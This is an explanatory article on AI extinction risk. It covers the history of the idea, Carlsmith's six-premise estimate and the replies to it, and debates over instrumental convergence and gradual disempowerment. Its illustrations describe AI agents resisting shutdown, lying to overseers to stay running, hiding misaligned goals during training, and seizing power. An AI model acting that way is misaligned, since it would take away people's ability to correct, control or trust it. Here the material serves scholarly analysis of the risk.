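# Extinction risk from advanced AI and the attention it receives

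## What existential risk from AI means and where the fear came from

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems cause human extinction or permanently destroy most of what humanity could otherwise achieve. Some of the scientists who built the field take this possibility seriously, as do the heads of several AI companies. Others think the subject draws attention away from damage that AI is doing now. The disagreement is partly about evidence and partly about words, because writers tend to use "extinction", "existential catastrophe" and "loss of control" interchangeably, although they mean different things and an argument that establishes one may not establish the others.

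### Extinction, existential catastrophe and loss of control

Extinction means that every human being dies. Existential catastrophe is broader and also includes disasters that people survive but humanity never recovers from. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early definition in *Existential Risks* (2002), where an existential risk is one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A world war fought with conventional weapons does not qualify, and neither does a Nazi-style empire that lasts a decade, because humanity could eventually recover from both. Bostrom added that being able to recover from a disaster does not make it acceptable.

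In *The precipice*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2020) distinguished three forms of existential catastrophe: extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which nobody ever recovers, and a dystopia in which civilisation survives but can never escape terrible conditions. An existential catastrophe therefore need not cause extinction. A world government that no one could ever remove might keep billions of people alive but end nearly everything they could have hoped for. In the Future of Life Institute's *The Precipice* (2020), a podcast episode about the book, Ord summarised the concept as "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential" and gave the Black Death as an example of a disaster that falls short of this. It killed between a quarter and a half of Europe's people and perhaps one in ten worldwide, but civilisation did not collapse.

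Not every extinction is an existential catastrophe. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that humanity must die out at some point, if only because the universe will run down, and that an ending as late as physics allows would not be the kind of disaster anyone could act against. The catastrophe is dying out early, so Bostrom's revised wording of 2012, which Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* sets beside Ord's, uses the phrase "premature extinction". Bostrom also held that if people changed themselves so much that they no longer belonged to the species *Homo sapiens*, this need not be a catastrophe.

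That last point matters more for AI than for asteroids. If machines replaced people, intelligent life that began on Earth would have survived, and whether this was an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition would depend on whether the machines went on to build something worthwhile. Ord likewise allows that digital beings might count as humanity's "rightful heirs" if they could fulfil the potential that people have. Machines that had killed their makers seem poor candidates, but the definition alone does not exclude them, and either way a reader who cares about the people now alive will take little comfort from it. "Extinction risk" is therefore worth keeping as a separate, narrower term for the risk that every human being dies.

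Loss of control is different again, and means that people can no longer correct, stop or replace the AI systems that shape their future. If a system that nobody could switch off ran the power grids, food supply and courts of every country, and governed well, people would have lost control without anyone dying. Whether this was also an existential catastrophe would depend on what the system did next and whether people could ever take power back. People could also die without losing control of AI, for example if an entirely obedient system helped a malicious person design a pathogen. Anyone who argues that AI will escape control and kill everybody therefore has to show that both will happen.

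### Present harms, and the trouble with "long-term"

Present harms are the damage that AI already does or is about to do: fraud, deepfakes (fabricated images or recordings of real people), biased decisions, lost jobs, and injury to people who confide in chatbots. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is a review of the evidence, with an advisory panel from over thirty countries and international organisations. It treats the use of AI for scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery as well documented, but has little systematic data on how common or severe such cases are. It also covers loss of control, which it lists under malfunctions alongside ordinary unreliability.

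Some dangers fall between the two categories. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Such an attack would be worse than a present harm but very probably much less severe than human extinction.

Commentators often call extinction a "long-term" risk to distinguish it from present harms, but the label has become misleading. In Ord's definition, "long-term" describes what humanity would lose, not when it would lose it, and some researchers now place the danger within this decade. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that AI progress slows before 2030, and also plausible that it accelerates dramatically if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. Ord says that the most obvious reasons for concern are "rooted in the present", since the people alive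 at the time would have their lives cut short. This gives even people who are indifferent to the far future a reason to care about extinction.

### The servant that becomes master

The fear predates the electronic computer by about eighty years. On 13 June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by the young Samuel Butler signed "Cellarius". It applied Darwin's new theory to levers, clocks and steam engines. Butler argued that machines descend from simpler machines, and that their usefulness to people shapes them as natural selection shapes animals. People keep giving machines more power to regulate themselves, and Butler thought this power would do for machines what intellect has done for humankind. Eventually, he predicted, people would be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He expected the machines to be kind masters because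 they would need human beings to breed and repair them.

It is hard to tell how seriously Butler meant the letter, which includes a footnote on the vestigial organs of his tobacco pipe. He ends by calling for every machine to be destroyed at once, and claims that if people find this impossible, their servitude has already begun. This argument is too quick, because people could not give up wheat either, and few would conclude that wheat rules them. But versions of the process he described survive in current writing. It requires no plan and no malice in the machines, only a long series of improvements that each suit somebody. Butler reworked the letter into the "Book of the Machines" in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), as Osborne notes in *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise*.

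Karel Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, a Czech play of 1920 that opened in Prague the next year, turned the slow succession into a revolt. The word "robot" comes from *robota*, the forced labour of serfs, and Čapek's robots are artificial people made of flesh, not metal. A scientist at the factory secretly alters the formula to make a few hundred of them more human. Robots already serve as soldiers and far outnumber their owners, so the revolt succeeds easily, and they spare only one man, because he works with his hands. Radius, a ringleader who has read through a library, declares, "I want to be master over others." The MIT Press Reader's *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word 'Robot'* points out that humanity was doomed before the revolt began, because people in the play had lost the ability to have children. Čapek's target was industrial production and its effect on the people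 who live by it, but audiences mainly remembered the robots. When critics in London dwelt on them, he protested that he was "much more interested in men than in Robots", as quoted in an online introduction to the play, *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*.

The idea had appeared in satire and theatre before Alan Turing, who knew how to build the machines, took it up. Most of Turing (1951), *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio programme, is about how a machine might learn. A schoolmaster would teach it through games such as chess, using one key for pleasure and another for pain, until it could recognise for itself which situations were desirable. In a few sentences at the end, Turing supposed that machine thinking, once started, would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that the machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another.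 He concluded that "therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control" sooner or later, much as they do in Butler's *Erewhon*. He gave reasons to think that machines would become cleverer than people, but none to think that cleverness leads to control or that the machines would want it.

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) argued that people could lose control of machines even if the machines had no ambitions. He was answering the claim that nothing can come out of a machine except what people put into it, so people can always step in. His counterexample was a checkers (draughts) program that developed its own strategy by learning from its past games and, after ten to twenty hours of play and training, could beat the man who had programmed it. Wiener granted that people can perhaps come to understand any machine eventually,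 but they may do so long after it has finished acting, just as a driver may react too slowly to stop a car before it hits a wall.

Besides the speed of machines, Wiener worried about the instructions people would give them. In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy enchants a broom to carry water, and it obeys him exactly, but he nearly drowns because he cannot make it stop. Wiener imagined a bottle factory that is told to maximise output and ruins its owner by making bottles he cannot sell, and a military machine that learns from war games and wins on points at the cost of the nation's survival. If people cannot interfere once a machine has started, he warned, they need to be certain that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they want. Researchers now call this failure misalignment, meaning that an AI system pursues goals its makers or users did not intend. Wiener also argued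 that slave-owners wanted slaves to be both intelligent and wholly obedient, which he thought were incompatible. He guessed that a clever Greek philosopher enslaved by a less intelligent Roman must often have ended up directing his master.

### The intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes during the war, added the thought that the change might come suddenly. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. The argument, which the filmmaker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, quotes from Good's paper of 1965, is short:

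1. An ultraintelligent machine surpasses people at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow that left human intelligence far behind.

The first half of step 3 follows from what comes before it, but the explosion follows only with a further premise about how large the successive improvements are. If the first machine exceeds its designers by 10 units of ability and each later machine adds half as much as the one before, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on. Every machine is better than its predecessor, but the total gain never reaches 20. An explosion requires that the gains not shrink too quickly, and the definition doesn't guarantee this. A ceiling might still lie far above human ability, so improvement that levelled off would not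 necessarily be safe.

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". Good called that machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that later writers often drop. By 1998 he had changed his mind. In a biographical note that Barrat found among Good's papers, he wrote that "survival" should perhaps read "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

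### From a specialist worry to a public statement

The researchers who took up Good's argument took care to distinguish it from Čapek's. The Singularity Institute, a research group that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, dismissed the resentful robot as science fiction. It argued that the danger was indifference, because people need scarce resources to live and an AI might have other uses for those resources. This argument relies on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals have reason to seek the same means, such as resources and survival. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought such arguments together. In this literature, superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) reviewed the book for the journal *Futures* as a study of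 where AI might go and what it might do to human civilisation.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of computing's Turing Award, had joined Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind in signing a one-sentence statement. It declared that reducing the danger of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside other dangers to whole societies such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories gave no probability, date or account of how extinction would happen. The statement was deliberately short. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), its preamble explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that a succinct statement might open up discussion. The signatories endorsed a ranking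 of priorities, but the press release's headline made a much stronger claim about the size of the risk, describing it as "on Scale with Nuclear War". In September 2026, Altman and Hassabis were also among those who backed a call to slow AI development.

### What an AI agent is, and what the best ones can do

Unlike Čapek's artificial people or the draughts program that impressed Wiener, the systems now in question are built on language models, which are programs that have learned from enormous quantities of text to produce more of it. An AI agent is a language model with tools and a goal. The model writes out a step, such as a search or a computer command, and other software carries it out and returns the result. The model then uses the result to choose the next step, and the cycle repeats until the agent finishes the job or stops trying. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that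 agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. By December 2026 the best systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, though "often" is a laxer standard than "reliably", so the two figures are not strictly comparable. These systems work singly or in large teams, and they have solved mathematical problems that had defeated mathematicians for generations. They are not superintelligent, and their abilities remain uneven. Bengio and colleagues noted failures at counting the objects in a picture and at recovering from basic mistakes in long pieces of work, and the best models still fail at some things that most people find easy.

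### Two separate questions

How strong is the case that successors to today's AI systems could take control from people and end human life? Does that prospect attract more attention than the harms AI is already doing, and if so, why? Critics of the coverage tend to answer both questions together. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* describes a press "flooded with doomsday scenarios" in 2023, blames a small, well-funded network of believers, and calls the scenarios "riddled with holes". These claims may all be true, but a warning's funding does not settle whether the warning is correct. The essay's evidence on coverage mostly shows that journalists prefer bad news about AI to good, a preference that would also favor stories about present harms such as deepfake fraud. Karen Hao, a journalist quoted in the essay, doubts that the two kinds of worry compete. She says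 the long-term fears are "based on real short-term worries", which will grow if nobody deals with them now.

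## The argument that AI could take control from people

The modern argument tries to supply what Turing left out, namely why cleverness would bring control and why a machine would have any use for it. In outline:

1. Developers build AI agents that can plan, and that do better than people at work that brings power, such as science, business strategy or persuasion.
2. Training gives some of these agents goals that differ from the ones their developers intended.
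3. Almost any goal is easier to reach for an agent that has more resources and keeps running, so these agents have reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown.
4. Some of them gain enough power to prevail over the people who try to stop them.
5. People cannot recover control.

This argument concludes that AI could take control from people, and a further argument is needed to show that this would lead to extinction. It works only if every step is true, because the danger comes from an agent that has both the wrong goal and great power. A weak agent with the wrong goal is just a faulty product, and companies hope to sell powerful agents with the right goal. People could also lose control gradually without any AI system planning it, but the argument for that has different premises.

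This danger is unusual because its source would resist correction. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, contrasts it with a nuclear accident, where the fallout is hard to clean up but does not actively work against the cleanup. He is more cautious about the popular analogy that people control the fate of chimpanzees because people are more intelligent, so a more intelligent machine would control the fate of people. He points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans evolved, whereas people can shape the AI systems they build.

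### How training can produce goals nobody intended

Training software repeatedly adjusts a modern AI system's internal numbers towards behaviour that scores well on some measure. Developers do not write the system's goals into it line by line. They can see the behaviour and the score, but they cannot directly see what goal, if any, produces the behaviour, and several different goals might produce it equally well.

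Sometimes the measure fails to capture what the developers care about, as the output target did in Wiener's bottle factory. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026), a critique of the takeover argument, gives some small examples. Researchers rewarded one agent for keeping down the number of tomatoes it could see that needed watering, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Others wanted a system to stack a red brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's top, so it stood the red brick on end. In other cases the measure is sound, but the system learns a goal that only coincided with success during training. An agent that learned to open chests with keys also learned to pursue the keys themselves, and where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

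These systems were simple and their failures harmless, but a more capable system might be harder to catch. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists as a precondition for catastrophe that some systems know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. A system with that knowledge and an unwanted goal would have reason to behave well until training ended. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expects developers to handle such a problem badly. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he imagines a company that catches its system planning to kill everyone and retrains it until the plans no longer show up in tests. Such retraining may remove only the visible signs of the problem. Carlsmith answered that executives who saw such a plan would be much more alarmed than Soares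 imagines.

Soares also appeals to evolution. Natural selection strongly favored reproduction in humans, yet humans invented condoms. Carlsmith does not consider this strong evidence, because nobody was monitoring human evolution for such a divergence or trying to prevent it, and AI developers can do both.

Misalignment also varies in degree. Thorstad points out that a system that slightly overvalued situations in which people drink green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to worry about it. The takeover argument works only if systems care so little about people keeping control, or so much about something else, that they would accept humanity's permanent loss of power. Thorstad doubts that training on most of what people have written would produce such a crude system. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he describes as far from the best, to imagine that it was a superintelligence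 whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused, giving the reasons a decent person would give.

The refusal shows that the model knows what people would object to. But a system with a bad goal and a good understanding of morality would presumably give the same answer, so the test hardly distinguishes the two. The underlying idea is the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) sets out in *The Superintelligent Will*. He argues that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, where intelligence means skill at predicting, planning and choosing means to ends. Carlsmith gives the example of a program built to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent will not lead it to see that it ought to win. But the thesis is only about what is possible,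 and Carlsmith allows that intelligence and certain goals might still tend to go together in practice. Models' behavior when they have something to gain is better evidence than their answers to hypothetical questions.

### Why different goals call for the same means

The claim of instrumental convergence is that people can predict some of what a capable agent will do even if it has an unintended goal that nobody knows. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost all advanced systems would protect their goals from alteration, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) explained self-protection with the example of a chess-playing robot. If its goal is to play good chess, it should try to stay on, because it can't play when it is off. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) uses the same robot to illustrate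 resource acquisition, since it needs computing power and would benefit from money for chess books and tutors.

Bostrom named the idea "convergent instrumental values", which he defined as things that would raise an agent's chance of reaching its goal for a wide range of goals and situations. He concluded that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He thought the word "drive" was misleading because it suggests an urge. People with very different aims fill in tax returns because failing to do so would get in the way of those aims, even though nobody has a drive to do it.

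For example, a family might ask an AI agent to get four tickets for a sold-out concert by Friday. If the agent watches for returned tickets all week, it has a 90% chance of success. If the parents switch it off on Wednesday and look for tickets themselves, the chance falls to 50%. The family's request mentions only tickets, but an agent that ranks plans by the chance of getting tickets will rank staying on above being switched off. The same would be true if the family had asked it to find a plumber.

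Now suppose that the agent could stay on by falsely reporting that a seller was about to reply. If the parents would see through the lie half the time, and would then give up on the concert altogether, lying gets the tickets with probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 45%. Honesty, at 50%, is the better plan. If they would see through it only one time in ten, lying gets the tickets 81% of the time and becomes the better plan. The agent has the same goal in both cases but is less likely to be caught in the second. Good behaviour from a weak system is therefore poor evidence that a stronger one will behave well. The obvious remedy is an agent that cares about honesty as well as tickets, and cares enough that it would not lie however likely the lie was to work.

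Bostrom's own version has exceptions. Software can copy itself, so an agent may have little reason to protect any particular copy as long as another keeps pursuing the goal. An agent might also change its final goal on purpose, for example so that others can trust it to keep a bargain.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith, who then worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate how likely a catastrophe of this kind was by 2070, a date he chose because many of his readers could expect to live to see it. He considered systems that outperform the best people at some powerful kind of work, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people. He did not require that they be superintelligent. Each probability below is conditional on all the earlier premises being true, and the last column shows the running product.

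| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some of those in use seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
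| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The first figure came from Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress, which the report did not defend. He based the second on his expectation that planning and an understanding of power will be useful for many jobs, though he thought collections of narrow, specialised systems might do those jobs just as well.

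In premise 3, a "safe" system is one that would not seek power in unintended ways in any situation it actually encounters, even if it doesn't share human values. Carlsmith thought it would be very difficult to build a system that was safe in every conceivable situation. He was much less sure that this weaker standard would be so hard to meet, because developers can also limit what a system is able to do and where they use it. He expected ordinary testing to expose many unsafe systems. A deceptive system could pass these tests, but he regarded deception as a fairly specific behaviour that developers would be looking out for.

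For premise 4 he set the threshold at about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. The earlier premises already assume that unsafe systems exist and that people are tempted to use them, and he expected less careful organisations to use them first and put pressure on the rest. But smaller accidents would probably come earlier and serve as warnings, and nobody in business or government wants a trillion-dollar mistake.

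Premise 5 covers the struggle for control. A power-seeking system might hire people, lobby governments, develop new technology or coordinate with copies of itself. It might gain considerable power peacefully, by selling things people want. It might also behave well for years after release, until open defiance was worth the risk. Meanwhile, people would respond with product recalls, laws and perhaps international bans, and Carlsmith did not think that a trillion dollars of damage would inevitably lead to total defeat. He admitted that he had thought little about premise 6, which concerns power that people lose against their will. He left open the possibility that humanity might one day do well to share power with AI by choice.

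The product is about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the individual premises.

Carlsmith's 2021 estimate doubles to about 10% (0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95) if the first two premises are treated as certain and the others are left unchanged. Someone who thinks that recent AI progress has settled whether such systems are coming can therefore reach that figure without becoming more pessimistic about safety. Premises 3 and 5 matter more because people disagree about them more. Raising both from 40% to 80% gives about 21%, while lowering both to 10% gives about 0.3%. When Carlsmith put low and high values into all the premises, his results ran from about 1% to about 40%, and he reported that his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. The calculation is more useful for finding out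 which premise two people disagree about than as a measurement of the risk.

### Whether multiplying many steps understates the risk

Soares quickly gave the same six premises probabilities of 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to about 69%. He also thought Carlsmith's method was biased, because people who want to sound reasonable avoid extreme probabilities and tend to put each step near the middle. Six steps at 50% multiply to 1 in 64, or about 1.6%, and three steps to 1 in 8, whatever the subject, so splitting an event into enough steps can make it look unlikely.

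The article *Multiple stage fallacy* uses a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver as an example. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him at most a 50% chance of passing each, and concluded that his overall chance was at most 2%. By late March, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put the chance at 75%. A candidate who has passed four stages probably has some strength that the forecaster missed and that will help him in the fifth.

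Multiplying the failure chances of safeguards can greatly understate the risk that they all fail if they depend on the same thing. Suppose that two safeguards against an AI disaster both depend on how competent governments are. If governments are competent, each safeguard independently has a 10% chance of failing, and if they are not, each has a 90% chance. With even odds on competence, each safeguard fails half the time, so a forecaster who ignores the shared dependence would multiply 0.5 by 0.5 and get 25%. The true chance that both fail is half of 0.01 plus half of 0.81, which is 41%. Once the first has failed, the chance that the second fails too is 82% rather than 50%.

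Carlsmith's premises are conditional, so in principle he had allowed for this. But he and others may not really imagine a world in which the first four alarming things have already happened when they estimate the probability of the fifth. Carlsmith said he was thinking of revising premise 5 because trillion-dollar damage and total defeat might be more closely correlated than he had assumed. He also acknowledged that catastrophe could happen even if one of his premises were false, though he did not think most of the risk came from such cases.

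His main reply was that some claims do require many things to go wrong. If someone predicts that a person will win the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, get struck by lightning while a shark is eating them, it is right to multiply the probabilities of each step. Using fewer premises can hide how much a claim assumes. His own three-premise version, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, also gives about 5%, although Soares could answer that the same cautious person chose those numbers too.

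Soares then applied the same method to survival. Suppose that survival requires at least twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a research culture that takes safety seriously. If the probabilities of these are 50%, 75% and 60%, humanity has only a 22.5% chance of surviving. Carlsmith pointed out that this works only if survival requires all three, and two might be enough. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* warns of the opposite error, in which someone adds up the probabilities of many alternative routes to an outcome and a slight overestimate of each makes the total far too large.

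So the objection gives a reason to distrust a low product, but it doesn't support any particular higher number. Soares's total is about thirteen times Carlsmith's, and premises 3 and 5 alone account for a factor of more than five. Their disagreement over premise 5 is about how people respond to a scare. Soares cites the coronavirus pandemic, which he calls a ten-trillion-dollar warning, and predicted that the world would still fail to stop the riskiest research on viruses. Carlsmith finds that example fairly compelling, but he points to the strong public reaction to Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, which were much smaller disasters. If an AI system killed fifty million people before anyone stopped it, he would expect research bans and perhaps threats of war against countries that continued the research. Soares agrees that such a disaster might change minds, but he doubts that one will happen,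 because few systems would be powerful enough to do that much damage and still too weak to take control.

### The view that catastrophe is the default

In 2025 Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, made their case to the general public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book argues for the claim in its title and calls for an immediate halt to the development of superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) summarizes their position as the claim that people will by default lose control of any superhuman AI they build. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* describes the predicted result as the end of life on Earth.

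The claim is conditional, so it is easy to misread beside Carlsmith's 5%, which allows for a large chance that nobody builds the relevant systems by 2070. Treating his first two premises as true removes that chance and raises his 2021 figure to about 10%. Under the same assumption, Soares's figures give about 81%, and the book goes further. The comparison is rough because Carlsmith's systems need not be superintelligent, but different guesses about when AI will arrive do not explain the gap.

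Soares gives part of the reasoning in earlier comments, where he expects the machine to be indifferent to people rather than hateful. People would have the delicate task of using a powerful system to end the danger while keeping the future in good hands, whereas an indifferent system could choose among many cruder and more destructive actions. He expects alignment to be too hard to finish between the day one team has a dangerous system and the day somebody releases one, though he does not say it is impossibly hard. He compares hoping that alignment will turn out to be easy to a programmer hoping that new code will have no bugs.

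Carlsmith answers that there may be no such day. He expects years of work with systems advanced enough to reveal the real problems, during which developers would release them in limited settings, see what went wrong and withdraw them. He worries that the image of a single "big red deploy button" misleads people. The dispute is largely about whether the last system people can safely learn from will be enough like the first one they can't safely learn from for the lessons to apply.

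Reviewers found the book's argument less complete than its conclusion requires. Kraus (2025) states his objection in his title, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, thinks the book is more accessible than its authors' earlier writing but less coherent, and that it does not fully explain its premises. Unsettled questions are a poor basis for either near-certainty or reassurance, and the case for a halt could hold even if the odds of extinction were far lower than the book's title implies.

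### Is power really useful for almost any goal?

Philosophers have focused on step 3, and some doubt even the modest claim that power helps with most goals. In the best-known attempt to prove that claim, Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021 modeled an agent that moves between states of the world and collects a reward in each. They measured a state's power by how well the agent could do from there, averaged over the rewards it might care about. In a simplified version, the agent can enter a state called "off", which it can never leave, or stay in one of three rooms. Across all the ways of assigning four different rewards to these four states, "off" gets the highest reward a quarter of the time. In the other three quarters, a patient agent does better by staying on. The actual theorem is more general but uses the same kind of counting.

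Thorstad replies with a thought experiment he calls Dreamland. He replaces "off" with a hundred connected states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep, and can never leave. By the same counting, most arrangements of rewards now favour Dreamland. If the counting is a good guide to behaviour, adding a Dreamland is an easy solution to the danger. If it is a bad guide, because any sensible agent would regard a hundred ways of counting sheep as much the same, it was never good evidence that agents would resist shutdown. The counting also includes shuffled versions of an agent's values, although the agent acts only on the values it has.

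Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, responds to an earlier version of Thorstad's paper and defends part of the claim. He models an agent that faces a tree of choices and chance events and values each position by the best gamble still available from it. A position that offers every option another does, and more, is therefore at least as good whatever the agent wants, so the argument does not depend on counting goals. But real positions seldom compare this way. A year of computing time and the trust of a government each make possible things that the other does not, and which one is better depends on the goal. Tarsney proves that no convergent goal can rank all of an agent's options, and concludes that the idea contains some truth but may predict little. It predicts more for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, since someone who can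 do almost anything has nearly every option that anyone else has.

The words "a good chance" matter because a failed grab for power leaves an agent with fewer options than it started with. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what an agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to do. He finds a bias towards keeping its desires, as Bostrom predicted, and another towards choices that leave less to chance. In an online discussion, Gallow explained that seeking power opens up more later plans, which makes those plans more likely as a group, but that the plans are also less predictable, which counts against them. He had no idea which effect would be stronger. One possible answer is that power itself leaves less to chance, since an agent with money, backups and no rivals can carry out its plans. But the agent would first have to gain that power, and its odds of succeeding may be poor.

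Other critics dispute parts of the theory. Bostrom says that certain means promote many goals, but Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that existing philosophical accounts of promoting a goal do not support the dangerous version of the argument. Tarsney's framework avoids some of this problem by comparing only the options an agent actually has, though it assumes that the agent maximises expected utility. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler deny that a rational agent must preserve its goals. They argue that an agent that drops a goal no longer has it, and so is not failing to pursue any goal it has. The usual answer is that the agent makes the decision while it still holds the old goal. If that goal is to have as many paperclips as possible next year, the agent can foresee that dropping it today would mean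 fewer paperclips. Even if the objection succeeds, it applies only to goal preservation and does not affect the argument that agents would seek resources and survival.

### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad's main objection holds even if power is useful for every goal. He writes that money would help him with many of his aims, but he still would not rob a bank tomorrow if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Showing that power would help an agent therefore does not show that the agent would pursue it, yet Bostrom's definition links the two with only the word "implying". The takeover argument requires the even stronger claim that agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Wanting some power does not imply this, since many people want a pay rise without wanting to rule the world.

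Defenders reply that people decline to rob banks because of values that evolution and upbringing gave them, and that training may not reliably give AI systems anything equivalent. Tarsney argues only that if most possible goals favour seeking power, nobody should be extremely confident before releasing a new system that its goals are an exception. He says he does not know whether such tendencies will be hard to remove. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are more pessimistic. They expect AI systems to form goals that conflict with human ones, and call the record of existing alignment techniques "uninspiring".

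Thorstad is right that instrumental convergence is not enough to support the argument alone. It explains why an agent that places little value on human control would be dangerous, but the reason to expect such an agent has to come from the evidence about training. However, he attacks the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would seek catastrophic power, which is stronger than the argument needs. Carlsmith's fourth premise requires only that some of the systems in use do so. A few badly misaligned systems among many decent ones would satisfy it, but the fifth premise would then be harder to satisfy, because the misaligned systems would have to defeat people who had the decent ones on their side.

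## Gradual loss of control and the step from there to extinction

Butler's machines gained control because people kept handing them more to do, so they never had to defeat opponents, as a misaligned system seizing power would. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) develops that old idea into an argument about economies, states and cultures. These now serve people tolerably well, partly because people steer them on purpose by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also depend on people for labour, taxes and consent, so a government or an economy that ruins its people eventually ruins itself. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived in a society without it. If AI can supply what people now supply, the pressure to look after them weakens. Deliberate steering weakens too, since a strike has little force when nobody needs the strikers'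 labour.

Humans could gradually lose control even if every AI system did what its owner asked. Companies, ministries and voters, each following their own incentives, could together produce a result that none of them would have chosen. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this.

### What happens when work, taxes and consent stop mattering

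In the United States, payments for labour have stayed at about 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Most people can buy coffee because someone pays them to work, and farmers and shippers supply it because those people have money. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved on to jobs the machines couldn't do. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI may leave few such jobs, because it could do nearly all mental work. Wages might give little warning of this. In their simplified model, wages rise at first and then collapse before machines have taken over every task.

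Competition would push firms to hand work and decisions to AI, even if no one liked it. A firm that insisted on human approval for every decision would lose business to one that didn't. Firms can copy a trained AI system but must train each new employee separately, and most labour taxes and workplace rules apply only to employees. Students and employers may also stop investing in skills they expect AI to have soon, which would make people less useful and speed up the shift to AI.

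Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Rulers had reason to build schools and extend political rights because they needed educated workers and willing soldiers. Even a dictator has to keep the security forces loyal, because soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Automated forces might never refuse, and automated surveillance could let a government break up a protest before it grew. Officials might also leave the drafting and interpretation of laws to AI, until citizens needed its help to understand them.

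The nearest existing case is the rentier state, which gets its revenue from oil or similar sources instead of taxing its citizens, and tends to be less responsive to those citizens. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing AI, makes the same comparison and urges governments to pass the tax before they lose the incentive to do so. It also describes most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty, which is wrong about the two Gulf countries. Saudi citizens are on average fairly well off but have very little say in government. The comparison is therefore better evidence for a loss of political influence than for destitution.

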